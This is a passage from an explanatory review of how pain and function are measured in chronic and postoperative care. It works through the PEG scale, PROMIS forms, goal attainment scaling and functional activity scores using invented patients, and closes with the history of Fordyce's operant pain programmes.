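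They suggest that these patients' scores started too high to rise much. That may be part of the reason, but an average of 7 could still rise by three points. They also grouped patients by the Chronic Pain Grade, a separate questionnaire on pain and disability. The 32 patients whose grade got worse had started lower, at 6.2, and ended at 6.1. This is a small group, but until someone shows otherwise, a clinician shouldn't take a steady PEG score as proof that a patient's condition is stable.

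The table also shows that the team defined improvement by asking patients whether their *pain* was better. They did not check whether patients were doing more. The result is good evidence that the PEG score falls when people feel their pain has eased, but weaker evidence that it falls when they become more active.

### Pain, interference or function?

A principal components analysis finds the single combination of answers that accounts for the most variation between patients. If the three PEG answers were unrelated, the best combination would account for about a third of it. In the validation study, it accounted for 66% in the primary care patients and 81% in the veterans. If the three questions are equally related, the correlation between any two is about 0.5 in the primary care patients and 0.7 in the veterans.

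This justifies averaging the answers, since they mostly rise and fall together, but it also means that the answers about interference partly repeat the answer about pain. A person who hurts a lot will usually report that pain interferes a lot, and three questions give a clinician little basis for separating the two. The analysis cannot show what the shared factor is. It could be how badly pain affects someone's life or how distressed the person feels while filling in the form.

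The better test is to compare the PEG with a separate measure of function. The veterans had also completed the Functional Morbidity Index, which asks whether a person can do four activities without help. Its scores correlated 0.54 with the PEG and 0.47 with the four intensity questions of the Brief Pain Inventory, which means they shared 29% of their variation with the PEG and 22% with pain intensity alone. By this test, the PEG reflects general function a little better than pain scores do, but most of the variation in function remains unexplained.

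The comparison is somewhat unfair to the PEG, because a veteran with heart failure may need help with all four activities but have no pain, and he would correctly score 0. Krebs and colleagues had predicted a weaker link with a general measure for this reason. The PEG did clearly better than the four intensity questions when compared with the Roland questionnaire, a list of 24 statements about how pain limits a person. Its correlation was 0.60, and theirs was 0.41.

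A study of adolescents supports the same conclusion. In *Identification of high-impact chronic pain in adolescents with musculoskeletal pain* (2026), White, King and colleagues gave 263 patients aged 10 to 18 at three hospital pain clinics the PEG and a 15-question inventory about trouble with everyday activities at home, at school and with friends. The correlation between the two was 0.63. Adding the two interference answers to the pain answer improved the prediction of high disability from 0.21 to 0.38 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But the activity question alone was nearly as good as the whole scale. Given one adolescent with high disability and one without, it would rank them correctly 79% of the time, compared with 81% for the full PEG and 74% for the pain question.

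All these comparisons set one questionnaire against another, so patients' mood on the day may inflate the correlations.

### Two patients with the same score

Averaging can hide what happened to an individual. Hana and Joe, two more invented patients, both start treatment with 8 for every question.

| | Both at the start | Hana afterwards | Joe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Enjoyment of life | 8 | 5 | 8 |
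| General activity | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| PEG score | 8 | 5.67 | 5.67 |

Both scores have fallen by 29%, just short of the 30% that clinicians usually count as a meaningful improvement. Hana's pain is as bad as ever but interferes with her life much less. Joe has almost no pain but reports that it interferes as much as before. If either had answered one point lower on any question, their score would be 5.33, a fall of 33%, and the chart would show a success without showing whether pain or its interference had decreased.

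Joe's answers are extreme, and few real patients will answer as he does, because scores on the three questions usually rise and fall together. Smaller differences between the answers are fairly common, as the opioid group of SPACE showed.

Another problem is that the interference questions cover only interference from *pain*. Colin, whose painkillers brought his pain down from 7 to 3, still spends much of the day in bed. If the drugs now keep him there by making him drowsy, he can truthfully answer that pain interferes very little. Suppose he and Ruth both started at 7 on all three questions, and he now answers 3, 2 and 2. His PEG score has fallen from 7 to 2.3. Ruth, who is back at work with her pain unchanged, might answer 7, 4 and 3, for a score of 4.7.

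Both would pass the 30% threshold, Colin by a much wider margin. The PEG is fairer to Ruth than a pain score. For Colin, it is misleading in the same way as a pain score, because it has no question about what the treatment itself stops him doing.

### How large a fall counts

The 30% threshold comes from research on pain intensity. *Clinical importance of changes in chronic pain intensity* (2001) gave the first estimate from patient data of how large a change on the 0 to 10 scale matters. Clinicians and researchers later applied the 30% threshold to the PEG average. For example, *The Impact of a Novel Methodological Process for Needling Scars*, a study of a needling treatment for chronic pain, counted a 30% fall in the total as clinically meaningful.

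An analysis that pooled six controlled trials with 1,710 participants has now estimated the smallest important change for the PEG itself. People who said their pain was "a little better" had mostly improved by 1.0 to 1.75 points. The analysis gave 1 point as a reasonable threshold and 2 as the upper limit, and Goodie and colleagues now use that range.

The two rules often disagree. The percentage rule requires a larger fall from people with higher starting scores. Hana's and Joe's scores fell by 2.33 points, which is more than the upper limit of the points rule but less than the 2.4 points needed for a 30% fall from 8. Many patients start with high scores. Of 9,701 people who completed the PEG after screening positive for chronic pain in *Evaluation of a Chronic Pain Screening Program Implemented in Primary Care*, 59% scored 7 or more, the cut-off for severe.

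The PEG score is the average of three answers, so a three-point drop on the pain question alone lowers it by one point. A patient whose pain falls from 7 to 4 but who reports no change in interference has therefore improved by the smallest important change, on a scale that clinicians adopted to look beyond pain.

A 1-point change in one person's score may be due to chance. The pooled analysis put the scale's standard error of measurement, the typical error in a single score, at roughly 0.8 to 1.2 points. By the usual formula (1.96 × √2 × the standard error), the smallest detectable change is between 2.2 and 3.4 points, about two to three times the smallest important change. In the 2009 data, scores also changed among patients who said their pain was about the same, falling by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1.6. If these changes followed a bell curve, more than a third of those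 patients would have improved by a point or more. A 1-point threshold makes sense for comparing groups in a trial, where such errors largely cancel out. For a single patient, a clinician needs to see a larger fall, or the same fall at several visits.

Even a real fall in score may have little to do with the treatment. Among the adolescents that White and colleagues followed, about half of those who scored 6 or more at the start scored below 6 three months later. The researchers could not link these falls to physiotherapy or psychological care, although their record of treatment was crude.

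### Scales that keep pain and interference apart

PROMIS, the Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement Information System, is a family of questionnaires with separate forms for pain intensity, pain interference and physical function. *Preferences for Chronic Pain Treatment Among Indigenous Peoples* describes a four-question interference form on which patients report how much pain got in the way of various activities over the past week, from "not at all" to "very much". A US National Institutes of Health task force on chronic low back pain recommended the PROMIS intensity and interference forms for research.

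A longer version has six questions, each worth 1 to 5 points. *Quantitative Understanding of Advanced Novel Imaging Techniques for Fasciitis and Biosignature Yield*, the plan for a diagnostic study, describes how researchers convert the total to a scale on which the general US population has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Scores under 55 are within the normal range, 55 to 60 is mild interference, 60 to 70 moderate and over 70 severe. A patient at 65 reports interference one and a half standard deviations above the national average. The PEG has no built-in comparison with the population, and a score of 5 is only the middle of its scale.

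Hana's score would improve on the interference form, Joe's would improve on the intensity form instead, and the two scores would stay separate. These forms take more paper than the PEG, and scoring them requires a conversion table instead of a division by three. The interference form wouldn't help with Colin either, because like the PEG it asks only about pain. The physical function form might, since its answers run from "unable to do" to "without any difficulty", whatever the cause.

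The bands for mild, moderate and severe interference are statistical conventions that patients may not agree with. In *Defining chronic pain impact levels*, Cook, You and colleagues (2025) addressed this by asking clinicians and people with chronic pain to mark the scores that separate no, mild, moderate and high impact.

### High-impact chronic pain

The National Pain Strategy, a US government plan, introduced the idea of high-impact chronic pain and defined it as pain that limits life or work activities for at least three months. The category was mainly meant for surveys, to separate people whose lives pain restricts from the larger number who have chronic pain without such limits. *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual survey definition, which is pain on most days or every day in the past three months that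 limited life or work. About one American adult in 14 had high-impact chronic pain in 2019.

The Graded Chronic Pain Scale applies the same idea to individual patients. Its original version, the Chronic Pain Grade, which Krebs compared the PEG against, had four grades. Patients with low disability were placed in one of the two lower grades according to pain intensity, and patients with high disability in one of the two upper grades according to how limited they were. So even the most severe pain could not put a patient in the upper grades unless it also caused high disability.

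In *Graded chronic pain scale revised*, Von Korff, DeBar and colleagues (2020) reduced the Graded Chronic Pain Scale to five questions and three grades. Mild chronic pain has lower intensity and interferes less with life. Bothersome chronic pain is moderate to severe in intensity but also interferes less. High-impact chronic pain involves sustained limits on activity. Among 2,021 members of two American health plans, 15.4% had mild, 10.1% bothersome and 15.0% high-impact chronic pain. The high-impact figure is about twice the national one, probably because the people sampled and the questions both differed.

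As the scale's designers had hoped, people with high-impact pain had more substantial activity limits than people with bothersome pain on four of five indicators. They were also more likely to be on long-term opioids, which could mean that doctors prescribe opioids to the worst affected, that opioids don't restore function, or both. In *Graded chronic pain scale revised* (2023), a validation in US veterans, 23.3% had bothersome chronic pain and 21.1% had high-impact chronic pain. Both groups were more likely than veterans with mild or no pain to be on long-term opioids.

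By these definitions, Hana would probably have bothersome chronic pain, and Joe would probably have high-impact chronic pain if pain still limits him as much as he reports. The scale therefore shows a difference between them that the PEG average doesn't show. It is less useful for following treatment, because a patient can make real progress for months without changing grade, and the answers cover the past three months.

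White and colleagues tried to get the same information from the PEG alone. A score of 6 best identified adolescents with high disability. This cut-off found 75% of them and correctly excluded 76% of the rest, but 36% of the adolescents who scored 6 or more did not have high disability. White and colleagues advise a fuller assessment before anyone uses the score to plan treatment. They round scores to the nearest whole number, so 5.67 becomes 6. Two adolescents with Hana's and Joe's final answers would both count as having high-impact chronic pain under this rule.

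### The PEG in guidelines and clinics

The PEG's most influential endorsement came from the CDC's guideline on opioids for chronic pain. CDC (2016) advised doctors to set goals for both pain and function before starting an opioid, and named the PEG as a tool for tracking progress. It defined meaningful improvement as a 30% improvement in the scores for both pain and function. If a patient didn't achieve this, it advised doctors to consider working with the patient to taper the drug.

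CDC's checklist instead applies the 30% threshold to the PEG average. One way to apply the guideline's version would be to use the pain answer as the pain score and the average of the other two answers as the function score. Hana would then have no improvement in pain and 44% in interference, and Joe 88% in pain and none in interference, so both would clearly fail. Under the checklist both fail narrowly, and would pass if any one answer were a point lower. A doctor using the checklist and a doctor using the guideline could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same prescription.

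The 2022 edition kept the PEG and the 30% definition for both pain and function. Dowell and colleagues added that goals can vary with the patient, since someone with a spinal cord injury, for example, may realistically hope for less pain without better physical function. Dowell and colleagues also warned that insurers, lawmakers and others had turned the flexible advice of 2016 into rigid rules, and that some patients had suffered untreated pain, withdrawal and suicidal thoughts after rapid or abrupt cuts in their opioids. Some payment rules now use 30% too, and a threshold that is useful for starting a conversation can do harm when treatment depends on meeting it.

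Measuring change also requires a baseline score. *Difficulties with prescribed opioids* surveyed primary care patients in England who took opioids, nearly two-thirds of whom had done so for more than three years. In the survey, 67.5% had PEG scores between 7 and 10, though 41% found the drugs very or extremely helpful. Without a score from before the first prescription, a score of 8 after three years can't show whether the opioid has failed or has brought the patient down from 10.

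The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses the PEG in research and treatment programmes. The SPACE trial used it to adjust veterans' drugs. Goodie and colleagues describe a veterans' programme of six half-hour sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic pain. PEG scores improved over the first three appointments and changed little after that. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the early improvement the therapy caused.

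*Patient-reported pain and physical health for acupuncture and chiropractic care* reports a survey of veterans that used the PEG average to measure pain and a separate set of general health questions to measure physical health. Clinical reviews often describe the PEG more broadly, as *Primary care management of Long-Term opioid therapy* does when it credits the PEG with bringing function and quality of life into a simple questionnaire. The correlations support the survey's more cautious approach. The review makes a good point about time, however. A patient whose pain is unbearable at night may feel none in the clinic, and a question about the past week lets him report that pain without having to rate his current pain a 10.

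Some researchers have stopped relying on the average. *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives* (October 2026) describes a plan to use language models, a type of AI that processes text, to look for the three PEG topics in clinicians' notes. The researchers will class each topic separately as severe (7 or more) or not, partly because clinicians don't write about pain, enjoyment and activity equally often. At the military clinic where Goodie and his colleagues ran their pilot, staff were supposed to use the Defense and Veterans Pain Rating Scale at each visit, and the team analysed each answer separately to distinguish pain intensity from interference. A clinic that uses the PEG can do the same at no extra cost by charting the three answers next to the average, which would have shown the difference between Hana and Joe.

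## How are function goals set for one patient, at home and in hospital?

For chronic pain, a clinician and patient choose an activity the patient values, write down how well the patient manages it now, agree on what to expect by a certain date, and check then. After an operation, the goals depend largely on the type of surgery. The patient needs to breathe deeply, cough, turn in bed and walk, and nurses check this at regular intervals. Both approaches are more specific than the PEG's question about general activity. But someone has to judge what a good result would be, and any treatment will look successful if the goal is too easy.

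### Choosing an activity, a baseline and a date

The Indian Health Service's *Function-Based Objectives*, guidance from the US government's health service for American Indians and Alaska Natives, suggests goals such as sleeping, walking, working and connecting with friends. It also describes a patient much like Colin, who reports far less pain but is bedridden, and concludes that this "is not a success". A sample scale in the guidance assumes that pain limits enjoyment, work, mood, activity, sleep, walking and relationships, in that order. Paul, the car mechanic, has lost sleep and enjoyment but not work, so he doesn't fit on that scale. Because people lose different things to pain, a clinician has to ask each patient which losses matter.

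Suppose that, before the treatment that got her back to work, Ruth tells a physiotherapist she wants her life back. Nobody could check in three months whether she had met that goal. Rehabilitation teams often use the acronym SMART, which Turner-Stokes's *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation* spells out as specific, measurable, attainable, realistic and timely. The physiotherapist asks what Ruth would do if her back were better, and Ruth says she would walk to the shop. At present she gets to the end of her street and turns back, and the physiotherapist records this as her baseline. They agree that in twelve weeks she should be able to walk to the shop and back with one rest.

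They also need to discuss what could stop her. In *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease*, a study of cardiac rehabilitation, participants named the obstacles they expected and made a plan for each. Ruth might fear that a bad day means she has damaged her back, and she is more likely to keep walking if someone has explained beforehand that bad days are normal.

The review date should allow for slow progress. The Indian Health Service warns that returning to activities takes months or years and that patients sometimes plateau. At the London rehabilitation unit where Turner-Stokes works, staff review small staged goals every fortnight but score the main objectives only once. In the guide's example, they do this three to four months after treatment.

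### Does setting goals help?

Goal setting may be a treatment as well as a way of measuring one. In a Sydney trial, *Combined education and patient-led goal setting intervention reduced chronic low back pain* (Gardner, Refshauge and colleagues, 2019), patients who learned about pain and chose their own goals had less disability and less pain after 12 months than patients who got simple advice to exercise. Gardner and colleagues acknowledged that one investigator treated the whole goal-setting group and that many people in the comparison group dropped out early. The patients also knew which treatment they were getting, and the trial can't separate the effect of the goals from that of the education. A further trial, Neuroscience Research Australia's *Pain Education and Patient-led Goal Setting*, compares the same combination with written advice, so it won't separate them either.

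A Cochrane review covered 39 trials with 2,846 patients, mainly people with long-term muscle and joint problems or chronic pain. According to *Improving consultations for persistent musculoskeletal low back pain in orthopaedic spine settings*, the review found that goal setting may improve quality of life, mood and confidence rather than physical outcomes. This result is awkward because the goals are mostly physical, but the benefits may still be worth having.

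### The Patient-Specific Functional Scale

The simplest way to score personal goals is the Patient-Specific Functional Scale, which Stratford and three co-authors published in 1995. The patient names up to five activities that have become difficult or impossible and rates each from 0 (unable to do it) to 10 (able to do it as well as before the injury). At later visits, the clinician reads out the same list and the patient rates each activity again. The score is the average of the ratings, and a higher score is better, unlike on the PEG. Ruth's ratings might look like this.

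| | At the start | After twelve weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting at a desk for a morning | 1 | 6 | +5 |
| Sleeping through the night | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Walking to the shop | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Average | 2.7 | 6.0 | +3.3 |

Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Patient-Specific Functional Scale* (2017), a version of the form from an American rehabilitation hospital, gives the smallest detectable change as 2 points for the average and 3 points for a single activity. The change in Ruth's average easily passes this threshold, as do the changes in her ratings for desk work and sleep. The change in her walking rating does not, although she now gets to the shop, which is a more precise measure of her walking than the rating.

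The 2-point figure comes from 63 people with back pain, whose answers barely changed when researchers asked them twice (a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). Reliability was lower in people with chronic neck pain (0.82, according to *A virtual reality intervention for fear of movement for Veterans*) and, for the English version, in people with shoulder pain (0.70, according to *A comparison between measurement properties of four shoulder-related outcome measures*). In the veterans' study, a gain of 1.3 points counts as a small but important improvement. As with the PEG, this is below the smallest detectable change.

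The scale's correlation with the Roland questionnaire on back pain disability was 0.67, according to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab. The PEG's was 0.60 in a different and larger group. Letting patients choose the activities therefore doesn't produce a very different picture of how disabled they are, but it has the advantage that the clinician knows which activities the score describes.

Comparing current ability with ability "before the injury" is hard for someone whose pain began fifteen years ago, because they would be older and slower by now anyway. The scores also can't be used to rank patients, since one person's 6 may be for walking to the shop and another's for running ten kilometres.

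Whoever issues the form can also influence which activities patients list. WSIB's *Patient-Specific Functional Scale (PSFS)* (2017), the version from Ontario's workers' compensation board, requires clinicians to ask for at least two work-related tasks. The board has an interest in work, but the form also has room for three other activities.

### Goal attainment scaling

With the Patient-Specific Functional Scale, Ruth judges afterwards how well she is doing, whereas in goal attainment scaling she and her team decide in advance what score each result will get. Kiresuk and Sherman devised the method in the 1960s for mental health services, and others have since used it in elderly care, brain injury and chronic pain.

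A patient usually has three or four goals. For each, the team describes the result it thinks most likely with the planned treatment, which scores 0. A somewhat better result scores +1 and a much better one +2, while a somewhat worse result scores −1 and a much worse one −2. The patient's starting point usually scores −1, or −2 if they could not be any worse on that goal.

Patients sometimes hope for more than their team expects. Turner-Stokes gives the example of a patient who wants active use of a weakened hand, when the team expects her to be able to use it only as a prop. The team can put use as a prop at 0 and active use at +2. Her aim then stays on the scale, but she knows it would be an exceptional result.

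Ruth's goals are to work three mornings a week, to walk to the shop and back with one rest, and to wake from pain only once a night. After twelve weeks she works five mornings (+1), walks to the shop without resting (+1) and wakes once a night (0). The team then combines the scores in a formula:

T = 50 + 10Σwx / √((1−ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

Here x is the score for each goal, w is the goal's weight, and Σ means "add up over all the goals". ρ is the expected correlation between scores on different goals, and teams usually set it at 0.3. The expression under the square root is the variance of Σwx when scores on each goal have a standard deviation of 1 and any two goals have a correlation of ρ. Dividing by its square root puts patients with different numbers of goals on the same scale. If teams predict well, T averages 50 across many patients, with a standard deviation of 10.

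Ruth's three goals each have a weight of 1, so her Σwx is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The square root is √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = √4.8, or 2.19, so T = 50 + 20 ÷ 2.19 = 59.1. Her starting score was 31.7, because being off work altogether counted as −2 and the other two goals each started at −1.

Now suppose that a more cautious physiotherapist had set the sleep goal. The table shows how often pain wakes Ruth at each score.

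| Score | Original goal | Easier goal |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Never | Some nights or never |
| +1 | Some nights only | Once a night |
| 0 | Once a night | Twice a night |
| −1 | Two to four times a night | Three or four times a night |
| −2 | Five or more times a night | Five or more times a night |

Ruth still wakes once a night, but this now scores +1. Σwx rises to 3, and T rises to 50 + 30 ÷ 2.19 = 63.7. Her score is 4.6 points higher, nearly half a standard deviation, although her sleep has not changed.

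A kind clinician may set easy goals to encourage people, which raises scores without anyone cheating. Turner-Stokes recommends checking the average score across all of a team's patients. If it is well above 50, the goals were probably too cautious, and if it is well below, too ambitious. The check doesn't work for a single patient, and an average of 58 could also mean that the treatment worked better than expected. In a randomised trial, researchers can avoid much of the problem by setting everyone's goals before allocating treatments, as the cardiac rehabilitation study did. Easy goals should then raise both groups' scores by about the same amount.

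*Goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure for randomised controlled trials* (Logan, Jegatheesan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 trials and found that only five reported any check on the goals. In two of those five, the check was that therapists worked with participants to keep the goals realistic. Seventeen of the 38 trials didn't report whether the final scores came from the patient's account or from an observer. The scale also varies. In *Evaluating Traditional Chinese Medicine Interventions on Chronic Low Back Pain*, −2 and +2 stood for the worst and best possible outcomes, rather than much worse and much better than expected.

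Teams can weight each goal by multiplying its importance by its difficulty, each rated up to 3, but a difficult goal then counts for more when the patient misses it as well as when she reaches it. If a patient misses a goal with a weight of 3 (−1) and beats one with a weight of 1 (+1), T is 44.2, compared with 50 if the weights are equal. Turner-Stokes reports that weighting usually changes little and that equal weights are good enough.

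Goal attainment scaling can also measure pain. The guide's worked example is a woman with shoulder pain after a stroke. Two of her four scores are for pain intensity and waking because of pain, and another is for driving. She passed her driving assessment but scored −1 for driving because her adapted car had not arrived when she left hospital, which neither she nor the team could control. Turner-Stokes compares the method to measuring "with a piece of elastic" and advises using it alongside standard questionnaires.

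### Movement after an operation

After major surgery, moving early helps prevent chest complications and blood clots. Staff therefore judge pain relief partly by whether the patient can make the necessary movements, which vary with the operation. At a university hospital in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, the pain team's nurses expect patients to sit in a chair for thirty minutes on the first morning after open abdominal surgery, and to walk to the bathroom the day after a hip replacement.

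*Moving beyond pain scores* (van Boekel, Vissers and colleagues, 2017) compared these judgments with pain scores in the hospital's records for 9,082 patients. On the day after surgery, about 47% of patients who rated their pain on movement at 7 called it acceptable, and 33% made all the required movements. Patients with scores of 0 to 4 called their pain unacceptable in 9% of assessments. A ward that gave more painkiller for every score above 4 would often give it to people who didn't want it and could move well without it.

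The pain score was still informative, as two-thirds of the patients with a score of 7 were not moving as they should. On the first day, if one patient moved well and another didn't, the one who didn't would have had the higher score 86% of the time. The same nurse recorded both the score and how well the patient moved, which probably made them agree more. Van Boekel and colleagues thought the score too weak to guide treatment by itself, which is reasonable when asking a patient to cough takes so little effort.

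The standard way to record such movements is the Functional Activity Scale, also called the Functional Activity Score. A nurse asks the patient to do something the wound makes painful, such as coughing after chest surgery, then watches and records A, B or C. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Quality statement 2* defines these letters differently from *Improving pain management through addition of the functional activity score*, in which Tong, Konstantatos and colleagues used the scale in China.

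| | Australian standard | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the activity without limitation due to pain | Pain does not restrict the activity |
| B | Does the activity, but with moderate to severe pain | Pain partly limits the activity, but the patient can largely do it |
| C | Cannot complete the activity because of pain or side effects of pain treatment | Pain severely limits the activity |

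A patient who coughs properly but rates the pain 7 is a B by the Australian definition but could be an A by the other, so the Australian B depends partly on the pain score. The Australian C, though, has the important advantage of including patients whom opioids have made too drowsy to sit up, so the nurse knows that they may need less of the drug.

In an earlier study of the Chinese version, nurses' ratings were highly consistent (0.93) and correlated with pain scores at 0.48, so the two measures share about a quarter of their variation. This suggests that the letters add something to the pain score, but not that they predict recovery.

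Tong and colleagues tested whether acting on the letters helps. All 83 patients had had open chest or abdominal surgery and had a pump that gave them a dose of painkiller, including an opioid, when they pressed a button. For the first 43 patients, nurses recorded the letters every four hours without acting on them. Staff then had intensive training. For the next 40 patients, they told anyone with a B or C and a pain score above 4 on movement to press the button, and a doctor gave extra painkiller after two Cs in a row with a score above 4.

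Over the first 24 hours, the median pain score on coughing was 3 with the rule and 6 without it. With the rule, 3 of 40 patients had a C, compared with 13 of 43 before. The number with an A was similar (4 and 3), so the rule mostly moved patients from very limited (C) to somewhat limited. With the rule, 35% of patients pressed the button before doing something painful, compared with 12% without it. Judging pain by movement doesn't necessarily mean giving less opioid, and here it seems to have led patients to use the pump at more useful times.

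The study can't show how much of this was due to the scale. Tong and colleagues didn't randomise patients, the group without the rule had more lung operations, and the extra training may have improved care in other ways. The rule used the pain score as well as the letter. The researchers stopped measuring after a day, too early to see whether patients had fewer chest complications or went home sooner.

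*Improving the assessment of acute pain in adult inpatients* (Adcock, 2025) describes a similar score that staff in Leeds tried with 79 patients. There too, pain intensity did not always predict how far pain limited a patient. IASP's *Making sense of pain assessment after surgery* reports that patients generally accept pain of up to 4 after surgery, but only up to 3 if it interferes with function.

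### Scales based on conversation and on activities

The Clinically Aligned Pain Assessment replaces the numerical pain score with a short conversation. It covers pain intensity, sleep, daily function and how well the treatment is working (Hoang and Shay, *Clinically Aligned Pain Assessment*, 2020). The nurse discusses each topic with the patient and then charts a phrase for it. The phrases for function range from being unable to do anything because of pain to being able to do everything the patient needs to.

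This resembles the conversation that Ballantyne and Sullivan wanted, but its effect on recovery is uncertain. *Quality Improvement Project* (2017) describes how a large hospital in the American Midwest adopted the tool and looked at patient satisfaction, which doesn't show whether patients could get out of bed. Hagstrom, O'Conner-Von and Tracy (2022) surveyed 110 nurses at a hospital that had used the tool for six years, asking how it compared with the 0 to 10 scale. Their paper, *Survey of Nurses’ Use of the Clinically Aligned Pain Assessment (CAPA) Tool*, noted that research on hospital function tools was limited.

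The Activity-Based Checks of Pain use pictures of everyday activities. Hierl, Moran and colleagues (*ABCs of Pain*, 2021) tried an early version with 39 people having a hip replacement. The patients rated their pain during seven activities, from sleeping to climbing stairs. The researchers weighted each rating by how hard doctors thought the activity was, then added up the results. The total correlated with the ordinary pain score at 0.40 to 0.56, depending on the stage.

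Hierl and colleagues also looked at how much opioid patients took in the two weeks after going home. The total score before discharge did not predict it, but pain on sitting up (correlation 0.42), walking in the room (0.35) and walking outside the room (0.36) did. They concluded that doctors should assess pain using these three activities. However, the plain 0 to 10 score before discharge correlated more strongly with later opioid use (0.57) than any activity did. Of the 24 correlations they tested between activity scores and opioid use, four were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

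Neither scale was clearly related to the amount prescribed, so the surgeons don't seem to have acted on either one. The median prescription was equivalent to 625 mg of morphine, and the median patient took 270 mg.

A later version is for chronic pain. Virgen, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of Activity-Based Checks (ABCs) of Pain, A Functional Pain Scale*, gave it to 304 people recruited online who reported chronic pain. People said whether they could do each of 24 activities, such as driving, bathing or playing with a child. If they could, they marked how much it hurt. If they couldn't because of pain, they marked how much they thought it would hurt. The scores had moderate to strong correlations with older questionnaires, and people gave fairly similar answers two weeks later (test-retest reliability 0.74).

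The yes or no answers are about function, but the marks are pain scores for particular activities, so a clinic that charted only the marks could miss Ruth's return to work.

### What American hospitals must now do

The Joint Commission turned towards function in 2018, but Hierl and colleagues noted in 2021 that the 0 to 10 scale was still the main tool in clinical settings. The current requirements, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), took effect in January 2026. When hospitals reassess pain, they must document the patient's response to treatment, its side effects, and progress towards pain management goals "including functional ability". The examples are taking a deep breath, turning in bed and walking with improved pain control.

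Reducing pain is still a goal. Hospitals must involve patients in setting realistic expectations and measurable goals for the "degree, duration, and reduction of pain". They must also discuss how to judge progress, for example by pain relief and better physical and psychosocial function.

The Australian standard is more specific than the Joint Commission's. It calls for clinicians to assess function with an evidence-based tool before prescribing an opioid for acute pain, and to consider the result together with the pain score. The Joint Commission doesn't require a particular function scale, so a hospital could chart a 0 to 10 score and add a note that the patient walked. It also doesn't specify what staff should do for a patient who rates the pain 7 and has just walked to the bathroom without help.

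## Does care aimed at function work better than care aimed at the pain score?

Programmes that aim at function usually leave people with chronic back pain less disabled than the care they would otherwise have had, and they ease the pain a little too. In some trials, more patients also go back to work. It is harder to say how much of this comes from the aim, because the programmes also give patients many more hours of treatment and different kinds of it. Few trials come close to testing the aim by itself.

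### Medicine by the clock

Wilbert Fordyce, a psychologist in the rehabilitation department of the University of Washington in Seattle, did more than anyone to start this kind of care. In the John C. Liebeskind History of Pain Collection's *Oral History Interview with Wilbert E. Fordyce* (2001), recorded in 1993, he traced it to a patient in the 1960s, a chemist whose rheumatoid arthritis was in remission but who still could not move well. One Thursday the man said he couldn't bear the touch of his sleeve on his arm, and he stayed in bed.

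That Friday a visiting psychologist, Jack Michael, lectured on how strongly other people's reactions shape what a person does. On Monday Fordyce and two doctors agreed to look out of the window whenever the chemist mentioned pain. They did this for two or three minutes and left. The chemist got up, dressed and went to his exercises. He never missed another session, although by Tuesday he had worked out what they were doing and complained to the nurses about it.

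Fordyce called the idea "harebrained" and said that nobody could claim cause and effect from it. But it fitted operant conditioning, the theory that people do more of what brings a reward and less of what doesn't. He applied this to pain behaviour, meaning anything people do that shows others they are in pain, such as limping, groaning, lying down or asking for tablets. On an ordinary ward, each of these soon brings a drug, rest or a nurse's sympathy, while exercise mostly brings more pain. Staff can therefore unintentionally train a patient to stay in bed, even one who isn't pretending.

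Fordyce and his colleague Roy Fowler devised a way to reverse these rewards. Nurses would give painkillers at fixed times, whether or not the patient complained, so that asking no longer brought a dose. They mixed the drug into a syrup that hid its colour and taste, so they could lower the dose without the patient noticing. Patients would exercise to a quota, such as a set number of laps, and rest when they finished it rather than when they hurt. Staff would then raise the quota gradually. They would also give complaints little attention.

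On this view, adjusting a drug's dose to the pain score rewards high scores. Colin, the invented back pain patient who stays in bed on strong painkillers, gets a bigger dose whenever he reports a 7 and no change when he reports a 3. He can be honest and still learn to notice his back more in the days before an appointment.

The first patient on the new regime dismantled wrecked cars for a living. One had fallen on him when a jack broke. He had had about two operations and hadn't worked for two years. He arrived using canes and addicted to his painkillers, and he went back to heavy work. The third patient had been lying down for 22 to 23 hours a day. She began walking fast laps of the ward, and on a trip to see her parents she had her husband stop the car so she could walk 1.1 miles beside the freeway.

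These are case histories, and Fordyce had no control group. He had at most three of the department's thirty beds, so he gathered cases slowly. According to *foundations from the Foundation*, from the American Psychological Association's rehabilitation division, his team did a follow-up study in the early 1970s in which inpatients became more active and took less medication. By 1982 many hospitals had copied the method. *External contingency management for chronic pain*, a critical review from that year, judged it promising for improving physical functioning and reducing painkiller use, but found the studies too weak for firm conclusions.

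### Did patients learn to hide their pain?

One objection is that if staff look away whenever a man says he hurts, he will stop saying so, though he may hurt just as much as before. The chemist did stop, and he knew why. The objection applies most to studies that counted fewer complaints as a success. In *An evaluation of a behavioral program for chronic pain*, 121 patients showed less verbal and nonverbal pain behaviour after four weeks as inpatients. But patients will probably complain less when staff respond less to complaints, whatever has happened to the pain. By Goodhart's law, complaints, like the pain score, become a worse measure of pain once reducing them is the goal.

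The same patients also did more, took fewer painkillers and were more likely to have jobs. These changes are much harder to explain by politeness, because a patient can keep quiet about pain to please a nurse but can't go back to dismantling cars without doing the work. Experiments have also generally supported the learning theory's idea that rewards affect pain behaviour, according to *Operant learning theory in pain and chronic pain rehabilitation* (2012).

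None of this answers the objection for a patient who functions well and still hurts. In the 1993 interview, the pain researcher John Liebeskind asked Fordyce whether he really believed his slogan, "If there is no pain behavior, there is no pain problem." Fordyce replied that if someone says the pain doesn't affect anything they want to do, and nobody can readily fix it, then there is no problem from a clinician's point of view. Liebeskind pressed him about someone who works, sleeps and has a normal sex life but hurts a lot. Fordyce didn't answer directly. He sorted people with back pain into a few with a bodily injury, those who mostly get better whatever clinicians do, and "chronic sufferers" whose unhappiness compounds an ordinary backache. He agreed that the slogan did not suit pain after an operation.

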